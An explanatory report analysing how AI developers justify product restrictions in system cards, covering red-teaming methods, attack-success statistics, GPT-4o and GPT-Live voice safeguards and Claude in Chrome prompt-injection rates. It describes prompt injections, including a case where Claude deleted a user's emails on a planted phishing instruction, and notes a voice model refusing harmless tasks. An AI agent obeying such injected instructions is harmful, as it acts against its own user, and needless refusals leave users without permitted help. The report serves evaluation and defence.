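# How AI Developers Justify Product Restrictions in System Cards

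## System cards, red teaming and what it means to check a restriction

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes about one of its own models or products, usually at launch. In it, the developer describes how it tested the system, which risks it knows of and what safeguards it has added. A safeguard, also called a mitigation, is any measure meant to lower a risk, such as extra training, a filter or a team that closes abusive accounts. Some safeguards are product restrictions, which limit what a product can do, where it can act or who may use it. For example, a developer might block an assistant from making bank transfers or open a biology model only to vetted laboratories.

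Developers often give their reasons for a restriction in system cards, but few outsiders can rerun the tests behind those reasons. It therefore matters how much a careful reader can confirm about whether the developer found what it reports and whether that finding supports the restriction.

### The documents and their names

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish system cards. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025), which covers a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes up the results, has typical contents. It describes the safety work before release, attacks by outside testers, ratings for severe risks such as help with weapons, and the safeguards. Smaller launches now get cards too. By late 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed cards for an image generator and a cybersecurity model, along with addenda for updates to existing models. Developers can also change a card after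 publishing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May, and its changelog includes a correction from six days later.

Google's usual document is the model card, which is similar to a system card but often shorter and covers only the model. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes its purpose as providing "essential information", including known limitations, mitigation approaches and safety performance. Google DeepMind puts the full evaluation results and mitigation plans in separate reports, such as the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), named after the company's policy on severe risks. Microsoft, whose Copilot assistant runs partly on other companies' models, describes the product in transparency notes and, more recently, application cards. Developers use these labels loosely, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler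 and colleagues, 2026) observes that model cards often discuss the surrounding system and system cards often discuss the model.

Developers usually publish system cards at launch, but not always. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, after promising governments this kind of transparency. A Google spokesperson replied that the company had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". Cards published on time can still become outdated, since they mostly describe the system as it was at release. OpenAI set up a separate web page for later results, which Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* contrasted with the company's system cards, which describe models at launch.

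### How a finding becomes a restriction

Red teaming is testing in which people or automated attackers try to make a system cause harm or break its rules. The name comes from war games. Red pieces stood for the enemy in the tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). The US National Security Agency brought the practice to computer security in the 1980s. OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024).

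Two kinds of attack come up often. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in a web page, email or file to make an AI agent act against its user. An agent is a model that takes actions such as clicking links, buying things or sending messages.

The path from attack to restriction has five steps, and the DALL-E systems illustrate most of them.

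DALL-E's testers found that "visual synonyms", wording that avoids naming a forbidden subject but produces a picture resembling it, got past the defences against sexually explicit images.

Staff then judge the risk. Ahmad and colleagues describe this as sorting examples by whether an existing policy covers them and whether they violate it. If no policy applies, the team decides whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. Red teamers help by grading each finding, for instance as low, medium or high, and explaining how they reached the grade.

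Next the developer chooses a safeguard. It can retrain the model or add a classifier, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs so that harmful ones can be blocked. It can require an agent to ask the user for confirmation before taking a consequential action. It can also restrict an ability to vetted users under a trusted access programme. For DALL-E, OpenAI strengthened the existing safeguards.

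Developers should then retest the restriction. For the later DALL-E 3, OpenAI used its language model GPT-4 to generate many more prompts like those the red teamers had written, and a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or rewrote requests that broke policy. This turned prompts that had once taken a person an afternoon to find into a test the company could easily repeat.

The last step is the release decision, in which someone accepts the residual risk (the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place).

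Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming is performative unless developers track, rank and fix the problems it finds, then verify the fixes. A developer can describe its red teaming in detail without reporting whether it took those later steps. What the results show also depends on which version the testers attacked. Tests on a model without safeguards measure what it can do, while tests on the finished product measure whether the safeguards hold. Findings from an early snapshot may be out of date by launch.

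### Three links between finding and restriction

A developer can connect a finding with a restriction in three ways, and they commit it to very different claims.

A **stated cause** is a developer's claim that a finding led to a restriction. Such a claim is useful as evidence because it could turn out to be false. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) gives a clear example. Before launching a tool that lets its model Claude operate a computer, Anthropic determined that the tool could help people generate and distribute spam. "In response", it built new ways to detect and act on abuse before the launch, and gave itself the ability to disable the tool for any account that appeared to be misusing it.

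Some developers describe their testing and then list their safeguards without saying which findings led to which safeguards. In its transparency note for the personal version of Copilot, Microsoft (2026) writes that it developed mitigations as it identified risks through red teaming. It then lists measures ranging from content classifiers to reminders to take a break, but doesn't match any of them to a particular finding. Its application card for Microsoft 365 Copilot follows the same pattern. The tests may well have prompted each measure, but Microsoft gives readers no specific claim to check.

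A developer can justify a restriction by citing a policy that predates the test. In the card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic notes that its Usage Policy and terms of service alone govern permitted uses, so a ban under that policy needs no red-team result to support it. A developer can also combine a rule with a test. In the deep research card, OpenAI repeats its rule that it can deploy only models that score "medium" or below after mitigation, and rates the product medium in all four risk categories. The test determined how the existing rule applied. Similarly, a developer can promise in advance to add stronger safeguards if a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. In these combined cases, a reader can check both the wording of the rule and the rating.

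### The six questions

The same six questions can be put to any of these documents.

1. **Does the developer state the restriction exactly?** "Additional protections" is too vague to check. "The agent asks before every purchase" is something a user can try.
2. **Does it describe the finding?** The reader needs to know what the attack achieved, though not necessarily how to repeat it.
3. **Does it measure the finding, and give the sample and conditions?** This covers how many attempts the testers made, against which version, and who or what judged success.
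4. **Does it state the residual risk?** The useful figure is the one from after the safeguard went in.
5. **Does it explain why it chose this restriction over others?** A finding that an agent can fall for hidden instructions might justify a confirmation, a list of blocked sites or no launch at all.
6. **Can an outsider test the restriction, or has an independent body done so?**

Anthropic's spam example does worse on these questions than its clear causal wording suggests. The restriction is only partly stated, since readers learn that Anthropic can disable the tool but not which signs of misuse lead it to do so. The post describes the finding in a single clause, gives no measurement of the spam risk before or after the new defences, and doesn't explain why Anthropic acts against accounts rather than, say, capping how many messages the tool can send. An outsider could test the enforcement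 only by misusing an account and waiting. These gaps don't make the restriction a bad idea, because the questions concern how much a reader can check.

### Reading the numbers

The third and fourth questions depend on a few measures that recur in the cards. Suppose testers send a chatbot 100 requests for malicious software and 900 harmless programming questions. A classifier blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 30 of the harmless ones, and the chatbot answers everything else.

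| Measure | What it counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success rate | Harmful requests that achieve their aim | 10 of 100, or 10% |
| Recall | Harmful requests that the classifier catches | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| Precision | Blocked requests that really were harmful | 90 of 120, or 75% |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that the system turns away | 30 of 900, or 3.3% |

A developer could reach perfect recall by blocking everything, so recall means little without the over-refusal rate. Precision depends on the share of requests that are harmful. If only one real request in 1,000 is harmful, then out of every 100,000 requests the same classifier will block 90 harmful ones and 3,330 harmless ones, and its precision will fall from 75% to under 3%.

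Developers like to report zero failures, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest failure rate still compatible with zero failures at 95% confidence. A system with no failures in 100 trials could therefore still have a failure rate as high as about 3%, and one with no failures in 1,000 trials could have a rate as high as about 0.3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same rule to doctors reading reports of operations with no complications.

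Anthropic (2026) summarises its system cards on its Transparency Hub. It reports there that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, responded safely to all 300 harmful requests in a test about elections and refused one of 300 legitimate requests (0.33%). By the 3/n rule, the result on harmful requests is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, and often they are not. In another test on the same page, Anthropic ran 61 harmful coding requests ten times each. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of them, so the rule does not apply directly. If it had refused them all, counting 610 independent trials would give a bound of 0.5%. But if the model tends to treat the same request the same way each time, the effective number of independent trials is closer to 61 and the bound closer to 5%. No such bound covers kinds of request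 that the testers never thought of, which a determined attacker looks for.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Microsoft researchers, describes problems with attack success rates. The rate often measures the share of goals that attackers reach rather than the share of attacks that work, so it rises with the number of tries. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The paper uses that number because one published comparison gave a jailbreak method 392 tries per request and its rival only one, then reported 89% success for the first and 31% for the second.

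The choice of test prompts can also mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activities that another study had treated as forbidden, and judged that only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy. Results can be distorted too by errors from the judge, the person or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which attacks actually succeed 50% of the time, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. Because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems, attacks appear to succeed 60% of the time on one and 46% on the other.

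An attack success rate is close to useless without the number of attempts. Anthropic gives both for a prompt injection benchmark, where an attacker had an 83.2% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5 and a 7.1% chance against Haiku 5.5.

Much red teaming does not measure how often attacks succeed, and it does not need to. Chouldechova and colleagues say it is often a kind of "existence proof", and Microsoft defines it as distinct from systematic measurement. A single successful attack shows that a danger is real, which can be reason enough for a restriction, but it does not show how common the danger is or how much the restriction reduced it.

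### Why developers withhold detail

Some details that would help a reader would also help an attacker. Ahmad and colleagues call this an information hazard, because revealing a little-known jailbreak can speed up misuse. Publishing the exact signs that lead a company to suspend an account carries a similar risk, since anyone who knows them can avoid them.

The problem extends beyond recipes to model cards themselves. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), a paper on child sexual abuse material, argues that a card listing a model's child-safety measures helps offenders find a vulnerable model as well as helping well-meaning users find a well-protected one. By that logic, even a plain table of results can help attackers choose a target. Anthropic reports that the prompt injections succeeded within 15 attempts against Haiku 5.5 in 0.2% of coding cases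 but 24.4% of cases where the model operates a computer through its screen. It published these figures despite the risk, and customers need them to decide where to use the model.

The case for secrecy is strongest for working attacks and detection rules. It is much weaker for the number of trials, the version tested or the error rate of the judge, which tell readers a lot but are of little use to attackers. Other material falls in between, because a company can reasonably keep it private but outsiders would need it to verify the company's claims. Brundage and colleagues conclude that publication alone cannot settle such claims, and propose independent auditors who see the confidential evidence and publish their conclusions. Companies already give financial auditors access to their books and penetration testers access to their networks on similar terms.

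## Risk-and-mitigation tables for voice models

A developer can tie a restriction to a reason simply by listing the risk and the safeguard side by side in a table. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) has a table like this, with test results for four of its six rows. GPT-4o powered Advanced Voice Mode, which let people hold spoken conversations with ChatGPT. The model handles sound and text in the same neural network, so it can pick up who is speaking and how they speak, and it can potentially copy a voice.

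### Four phases of testing

OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them. They tested successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024.

| Phase | Testers | Version | Conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | Early versions still in development | Single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards | Single and longer exchanges |
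| 3 | 65 | Later versions and release candidates, with improved safeguards | Longer exchanges |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, in the iPhone app | Longer exchanges in real time |

The testers used an internal tool in the first three phases. In the last phase, they talked to the model through the app, as customers would. OpenAI lists the topics they covered, from impersonation to copyright, but rarely says which phase produced a finding. Readers therefore usually can't tell whether a problem appeared only in an early version or remained until just before launch.

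OpenAI turned some of the red teamers' findings into repeatable tests. For example, according to a footnote in the web version of the card, their multilingual recordings revealed that one of OpenAI's voice classifiers worked better in some languages than in others. Other tests began as written prompts, which OpenAI converted to speech with its own voice generator, Voice Engine, and played to GPT-4o. It usually scored only the text of the answer. OpenAI warns that synthetic prompts may miss features of real speech such as background noise, unusual intonation and people talking over one another.

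### The six rows

At the top of the web version, OpenAI writes that it implemented its safeguards "based on these evaluations", which presents the evaluations as the reason for all of them. The explanations for individual rows are less definite. Some state a cause, some describe a risk and a safeguard without explicitly linking them, and some cite existing policy.

| Risk | Restriction | Link | Test result |
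| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying a voice | Preset voices only, with a classifier to block any other | Stated cause, but mainly a risk known from an earlier product | Recall 1.0; precision 0.96 in English, 0.95 in other languages |
| Identifying a speaker | Refusal, except for famous quotations | Side by side | Correct refusals up from 0.83 to 0.98 |
| Copyrighted content | Refusal, blocked music, no singing in the early trial | Existing policy, adapted to audio | None |
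| Inferring personal traits | Refusal or a hedged answer, depending on the trait | Side by side | Accuracy up from 0.60 to 0.84 |
| Disallowed content in speech | Blocks on certain severe categories | Existing policy | Two conflicting sets of figures |
| Erotic and violent speech | Blocks on requests for it | Stated cause, but a judgement rather than a finding | None |

The limit on voices is the strictest. ChatGPT speaks only in voices that OpenAI created with actors, and a classifier checks the output as the model speaks and blocks it if it doesn't match the chosen voice. OpenAI justifies the limit partly by saying it expected people to use copied voices to commit fraud and spread false information, a danger it had already identified with Voice Engine. It also found during testing that GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice by accident. The system card's web version includes a recording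 in which the model shouts "No!" and continues in a voice like the red teamer's. It links some of the accidental imitations to short, often inaudible messages, which users may send when they cough or talk to the app in a noisy car.

The accidental voice imitations are the best-described finding in the card, and ending the conversation when the wrong voice comes out is an obvious response to them. But OpenAI doesn't claim that they led it to limit the voices. The worry about fraud predates the tests and would have been enough reason to impose the limit.

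GPT-4o should also refuse to name a speaker from the sound of a voice, even a celebrity's. It may still identify the source of a famous quotation, so it should attribute "four score and seven years ago" to Abraham Lincoln, whoever says it. OpenAI justifies the refusals by citing privacy and surveillance risks, but doesn't describe a red-team finding. Between an early version and the deployed one, the rate of correct refusals rose from 0.83 to 0.98, and the rate of correct compliance with permitted requests rose from 0.70 to 0.83. The deployed model still failed to refuse in about one test in 50 and mishandled about one permitted request in six. OpenAI's text gives the gains as 14 and 12 points, while the figures in its table differ by 15 and 13, which rounding can explain.

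OpenAI trained the model to refuse questions about personal traits that the sound of a voice cannot reveal, such as intelligence, religion or criminal history, and calls guesses about them "ungrounded inferences." An accent or nationality may be audible, so the model should give a hedged answer, such as that the speaker sounds British. The accuracy of 0.84 covers both kinds of question, so the remaining errors could be guesses about people's intelligence, which would be failures of the restriction, or refusals to discuss an accent, which would only annoy users. OpenAI lists training as the only safeguard for both speaker identification and personal traits, with no classifier to catch failures.

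Outsiders can test refusals like these. In *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested an October 2024 version of the audio model on a large collection of speech tasks. The model declined to identify speakers, in line with the card, and to classify their ages. It also declined some harmless tasks, such as counting the speakers in a recording. On speaker verification, which means judging whether two clips come from the same person, its refusal rate differed sharply between datasets. The researchers suspect that the wording of the instructions or the quality of the audio caused the difference, or that OpenAI had trained the model to decline tasks it does badly. They deliberately did not try to get around the refusals, so their results confirm that the restriction exists but not that it resists attack. They also tested the developer version, whereas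 the card mostly concerns ChatGPT.

The rules on copyrighted material come from existing policy. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for copyrighted material, adapted some text filters to spoken conversations and built new filters to block music. In a limited early trial of Advanced Voice Mode, it also told the model not to sing at all. This ban is much broader than copyright requires, since it covers old nursery rhymes and songs the user has just made up. OpenAI doesn't explain the ban, but a likely reason is that a model can't easily tell protected songs from unprotected ones during a conversation. OpenAI reports no tests of these safeguards.

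Existing rules on dangerous content also carried over to speech. A moderation classifier checks transcripts of what the user and the model say and blocks certain severe categories of content. OpenAI reports conflicting figures for the share of safe answers. In the main text of the PDF they are 0.95 for text and 0.93 for audio, but in the PDF's appendix and the main text of the web version they are 0.99 and 1.0. OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy, so a reader can't tell whether the model gave unsafe spoken answers to 7% of the test prompts or to almost none.

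The row on erotic and violent speech is the only one where OpenAI says it chose a restriction "because of" a particular concern, which is that such speech may be more evocative or harmful than the same words in text. This is plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a test result, and OpenAI gives no figures for how well the block works. The safeguard is also narrower than its label. The classifier checks a transcript of the user's request, and OpenAI notes in the web version that it didn't design the measure to cover sound effects such as screams and gunshots.

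### The claim of "minimal" residual risk

OpenAI concludes that the residual risk of unauthorised voice generation is "minimal", mainly because its classifier caught 100% of "meaningful deviations" from the chosen voice in internal tests. The test clips included other preset voices, cases where the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and various human voices.

OpenAI doesn't say how many clips it used, so a reader can't apply the 3/n rule. It does give sample sizes elsewhere in the card, including 172 hacking tasks and 77 Amharic reading questions. If the voice test had been as small as the Amharic one, the true miss rate could be almost 4% under the rule. OpenAI also doesn't define "meaningful," although the definition determines which deviations count as misses.

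The claim may well be true for accidents. The chance that a copied voice reaches the user is the rate at which the model imitates someone multiplied by the rate at which the classifier misses it. If the model copied a voice in one conversation in 10,000 and the classifier missed 3% of those cases, a copied voice would get through in about three conversations in a million. But OpenAI calls the imitations "rare" without giving a rate, so a reader can't calculate the actual chance. This calculation also doesn't apply to deliberate attackers, because they would look for clips that the classifier misses. OpenAI reports no success rate for people who tried to fool the classifier.

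OpenAI acknowledges that it may cut off too many conversations in languages other than English, yet precision in those languages was 0.95, only 0.01 below the English figure. The average may hide much worse results in some languages. OpenAI explains in the web version that the sample covered roughly the 20 most-spoken languages and that performance varies among them. Precision would also be lower in everyday use, where imitation is presumably much rarer than in the test set.

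### Risks that OpenAI had not yet mitigated

OpenAI lists four problems for which safeguards were "nascent or still in development". First, copyrighted content remained a problem despite the filters. Second, background noise, echoes, poor audio and interruptions seemed to weaken the model's safety behaviour. Third, red teamers got the model to repeat false information aloud and to produce conspiracy theories. Fourth, the model sometimes spoke languages other than English with a non-native accent. For problems without a technical fix, OpenAI relies instead on its usage policies and on action against accounts that break them.

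The noise problem casts doubt on some of the other results because OpenAI measured unsafe spoken answers with synthetic speech, which by its own account may not capture background noise. The figures therefore probably come from conditions in which the safeguards work well. OpenAI calls its evidence about noise "anecdotal", so readers cannot estimate how much worse the model would do in a car or a crowded room.

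The red teamers worried that false claims would be more persuasive when the model spoke them with feeling. OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without competitive Senate races to study persuasion. AI audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips of human speakers, and AI conversations shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. OpenAI rated voice a low risk for persuasion, using preregistered thresholds. This is the most fully reported experiment on voice in the card, and its result counts against adding a restriction. However, it measured which party people would hypothetically support, not whether they believed false claims, so it doesn't fully address the red teamers' concern.

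OpenAI also noticed a risk of emotional reliance, for which it set no limit. Some early users talked to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, saying things such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI promised to study this risk further.

### GPT-Live, two years later

In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini. These voice models can listen and speak at the same time, and they pass harder questions to a more capable model in the background. They succeed Advanced Voice Mode, which OpenAI will retire on 11 December 2026, according to its help page *ChatGPT Voice*. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) is five pages long and has no table of risks and safeguards. It consists mainly of two new sets of tests for voice.

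OpenAI built one set from recordings of people who had agreed to share their conversations. It built the other by generating prompts from its safety policies and converting them to speech. The scores below compare the larger GPT-Live model with the model it replaced, and a higher score is safer.

| Category | Real prompts: old model | Real prompts: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: old model | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
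| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

OpenAI says these scores don't show how often the model is unsafe in ordinary use. It picked hard prompts, and it built the real-prompt tests around cases where the old models had fallen short. Building the tests this way favours the new model, because it tends to leave out prompts that the old model handled well and the new one might not. This makes the lower score on emotional reliance more worrying, since GPT-Live-1 did worse than its predecessor on prompts chosen for the predecessor's weaknesses.

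OpenAI calls that decline statistically insignificant but gives no sample size. If it used a standard test at the 5% level and treated the two scores as separate samples, a fall from 0.88 to 0.82 would become significant at about 270 prompts, so OpenAI presumably used fewer. With 200 prompts, for example, the result would be compatible with anything from a one-point improvement to a 13-point decline, so the test was probably too small to settle the question.

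The GPT-Live card still gives better evidence on emotional reliance than OpenAI offered in 2024, when it had only a few remarks from users and a plan for further study. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.1 addendum that it had added emotional reliance to its standard pre-release safety tests. Readers of the GPT-Live card can now see an unfavourable result and ask about it.

The system card describes the red teaming in a single paragraph. OpenAI writes that internal and external testers attacked the model before it had any safety training, then twice more as the safeguards improved. The launch post, *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), mentions only internal experts. Neither gives the number of testers or attacks. OpenAI says the early findings led it to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, which explains the company's priorities but not any particular limit on the product.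 It adds that the later rounds showed its fixes to be robust, which is hard to reconcile with the score on emotional reliance. The testers also worked without the system-level safeguards, which can interrupt a reply or end a call, and OpenAI reports no separate test of those.

The card covers voice cloning in half a sentence, listing it among the areas that were "policy-compliant by default". This seems to mean that the model didn't copy voices even before safety training, which would be a notable change from GPT-4o, which sometimes copied them by accident. But OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts, so the claim has the same weakness as the 100% recall figure from 2024. The restriction itself appears in the launch post, not in the card. The post says that GPT-Live uses predefined voices and has safeguards against imitating real people, but not whether those safeguards include the classifier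 from 2024. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026), which opened the model to outside developers in September, invites customers to ask about eligibility for custom voices but doesn't give the criteria.

The most clearly justified restriction in the GPT-Live card is on tools. The voice models can't run code and have little access to tools except through the models they delegate to, and OpenAI cites this as a reason they pose little cybersecurity risk. It promises to reassess its safeguards before it enables more tools. This promise is useful to outsiders because once OpenAI enables more tools, they know the reassessment should have happened.

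It is hard to tell when the promised reassessment is due. Developers can now connect GPT-Live-1 to their own tools through a second model, and OpenAI doesn't mention a reassessment in the post announcing this. By the end of November, ChatGPT's voice feature was running on an updated model, GPT-Live-1.1, which could use connected apps and, in some settings, a browser. OpenAI says users must approve actions on screen because the product doesn't accept spoken approval. Whether any of this triggered the promise depends on whether "additional tools" includes tools that another model operates for the voice model. The natural place to report a reassessment would be the separate system card that OpenAI lists for GPT-Live-1.1.

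### The six questions put to both cards

| Question | GPT-4o, 2024 | GPT-Live, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the restriction exact? | Mostly, with examples of what the model should refuse | For tools, fairly; the voice limit is only in the launch post |
| Is there a description of the finding? | One in detail, with a recording; otherwise mostly general risks | Names of problem areas, without examples |
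| Are there measurements, with samples and conditions? | For four of six rows, without sample sizes | For content categories, without sample sizes; none for red teaming |
| Is the residual risk clear? | "Minimal" for voice copying, plus four open problems | Scores on hard prompts, but no overall statement |
| Is there a reason for this restriction over others? | Rarely | Only for tools |
| Can outsiders test it? | Yes for refusals, as Lin and colleagues did; the voice classifier is harder | Partly, by using the product |

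Independent testing provided little support for the voice restrictions in either system card. METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that evaluate AI models, assessed GPT-4o before its card came out, but they tested its ability to act autonomously and to scheme against its overseers. In the GPT-Live card, OpenAI reports no outside assessment apart from external red teaming.

The GPT-Live card has better evidence than the GPT-4o card about what the model says. OpenAI tested the model on requests from real users as well as synthetic ones, compared it with its predecessor and published the categories where it did worse. But the card no longer lists restrictions with a reason and often a result for each. In 2024, someone who wondered why ChatGPT wouldn't identify a speaker could look up the rule, the privacy concern behind it and the failure rate. The GPT-Live card reports only that red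 teamers tried speaker identification, and it doesn't mention music or singing. OpenAI may have seen no need to repeat two-year-old rules, but GPT-Live has a new architecture, and the refusal rates measured on GPT-4o may not hold for it.

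## Attack rates and red-team accounts for agents that browse and act

Unlike a voice model, an agent can delete its user's email or spend its user's money. Agents also face a new kind of attacker, because anyone who can put text on a web page or in an inbox can attempt a prompt injection. Developers respond by limiting where agents can go and what they can do without approval. Anthropic has mostly justified these limits with attack success rates. OpenAI has relied more on written accounts of red teaming, although its cards also include some useful measurements.

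### The Claude in Chrome pilot

In August 2025 Anthropic gave 1,000 paying subscribers a browser extension that lets Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. Anthropic's launch post, *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025), reports a test of 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios, in which prompt injections succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one case, an email posing as a notice from the user's employer told Claude to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without asking. With the new safeguards, Claude recognised the email as phishing and deleted nothing.

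Anthropic set four limits at launch. It blocked Claude from some categories of site, including financial services, adult content and pirated content. Users could grant or revoke Claude's access to other sites. Claude had to ask for confirmation before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Only the group of 1,000 could use the extension.

The first rate, 23.6%, is 29 of 123 cases, but the second, 11.2%, doesn't match any whole number of cases, since 13 of 123 is 10.6% and 14 of 123 is 11.4%. Anthropic may have run each case several times. With four runs per case, 55 successful attacks in 492 runs would give 11.2%. Or it may have left out cases in which Claude never came across the attack, as it did in later tests, since 13 of 116 is also 11.2%. In that case, the two rates describe different sets of attacks. The post doesn't give enough detail to tell which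 explanation is right.

The sample is also small. If the 123 cases were independent, a measured rate of 11.2% would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 7% to 18%. The uncertainty is probably larger, because several cases share each scenario and may succeed or fail together.

Crediting the drop to any one restriction is even harder. Anthropic ran all its safety tests in an experimental autonomous mode, in which Claude acts without most of the usual approvals. The tests therefore largely bypassed confirmations, which are part of the permissions Anthropic calls the "first line of defense". The safeguards that could have lowered the rate include better standing instructions to the model, the site blocks and some early classifiers, but Anthropic reports only their combined effect. To separate their effects, it would have had to rerun the test with one safeguard removed at a time.

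eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* listed the site permissions, confirmations and site blocks, then wrote that "these steps" helped cut the success rate. That is a natural way to read the launch post, but the test doesn't support it. If anything, the 11.2% overstates the risk to a user in the default mode, who gets a chance to stop a bad action.

The block list is based on a judgement about severity. A successful attack on a banking site can do more damage than one on a recipe site, so it makes sense to keep the agent away from banking sites. But the attack rates don't show which sites are dangerous, and Anthropic reports no findings about adult or pirated content.

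The limit on access has better support, because an attack that works one time in nine is a good reason to keep a product away from most customers. Anthropic writes that it must fix some vulnerabilities before a general release and wants to get the attack rates "much closer to zero" first. It didn't name a target rate, though, so outsiders couldn't tell when it had met its own condition.

The same number can also support a much stricter limit. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to imagine that releasing such agents without fully reliable protection could be a good idea. The risk to users also depends on how often their agents encounter attacks. At that rate, an agent that met ten independent attacks would have about a 70% chance of falling for at least one. Anthropic did not estimate how often attacks occur,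 and one purpose of the pilot was to learn what malicious content looks like in real browsing.

Anthropic also tested four types of attack that only work in a browser, such as instructions in invisible form fields. The safeguards cut the attacks' success rate from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic doesn't give the number of cases, but 14 is the smallest number that could produce a rate of 35.7%. If there were only 14, a true success rate of nearly 20% with the safeguards would still be compatible with seeing no successful attacks.

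### Why the later rates don't form a trend

Anthropic has since published several lower rates for the extension. The latest are in its August 2026 announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, which cites improved defences as the reason for the wider release.

| Published | Attacks | Model and safeguards | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | 123 cases | Claude with the pilot's safeguards | 11.2% |
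| November 2025 | Automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| August 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional red teamers | Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| August 2026 | The same attacks | Opus 5 with the newest safeguards | 0% |
| August 2026 | The same attacks | Fable 5 with the newest safeguards | 0.3% |

The earlier rate of 11.2% and the later rate of 0.3% aren't directly comparable because the attacks changed. Opus 4.5, with what seem to be the same safeguards, did about twelve times worse on the newer of its two tests. Anthropic had retired an older test dating from the pilot because its newest models scored 0% on it even without the extra safeguards, so the test could no longer distinguish between them.

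The November test also casts doubt on how much the pilot's safeguards achieved. Anthropic tested four models against an attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work. The pilot's safeguards lowered the success rate from 13.8% to 10.7% for Sonnet 4, and only from 8.0% to 7.6% for Opus 4.5. They had halved the rate on the original 123 cases, but cut it by at most about a fifth against this more persistent attacker. Anthropic also writes that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks, so even the 1.4% may have been too low.

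Attack success rates can be compared fairly only within the same test. On the August 2026 attacks, the rate was 16.7% for Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025, and 0% for Opus 5 with the newest ones. This is strong evidence of progress, but Anthropic counts only attacks that reached the model, and fewer of them reached Opus 4.5. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of attacks, so readers can't calculate how far above 0% the true rate for Opus 5 could be. Citing the Opus 5 system card, The Decoder reports a 0% result across 129 scenarios in a different browser test. By the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios.

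Anthropic's help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives another attack rate, below 0.08% for Opus 4.8, on an internal test that combines known techniques. The page also warns users that the risk "is not zero" and that attacks outside the tests could lead to stolen data. This warning states the residual risk more clearly than the percentage, which covers only techniques that Anthropic already knew.

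More attempts also raise the success rate, but more slowly than if each attempt were independent. The technology news site VentureBeat cited an example from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%. Independent attempts would have reached that level by the eighth. Attacks evidently succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost always fail in others, so 200 attempts on one target provide much less information than attacks on 200 different targets.

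### When the user is the attacker

Anthropic found that its computer-use tool could aid spammers. This risk calls for different restrictions than prompt injection, where the user is the victim, because here the user is the attacker. Asking the user to confirm before the agent sends a message protects someone who doesn't want it sent, but it wouldn't stop a spammer, who would approve the message.

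This helps explain why Anthropic chose to detect misuse and disable the tool for suspicious accounts. To monitor computer use, Anthropic has a model summarise individual interactions and then looks for patterns across the summaries. This can reveal abuse that no single interaction would, such as a large number of similar messages that each look harmless.

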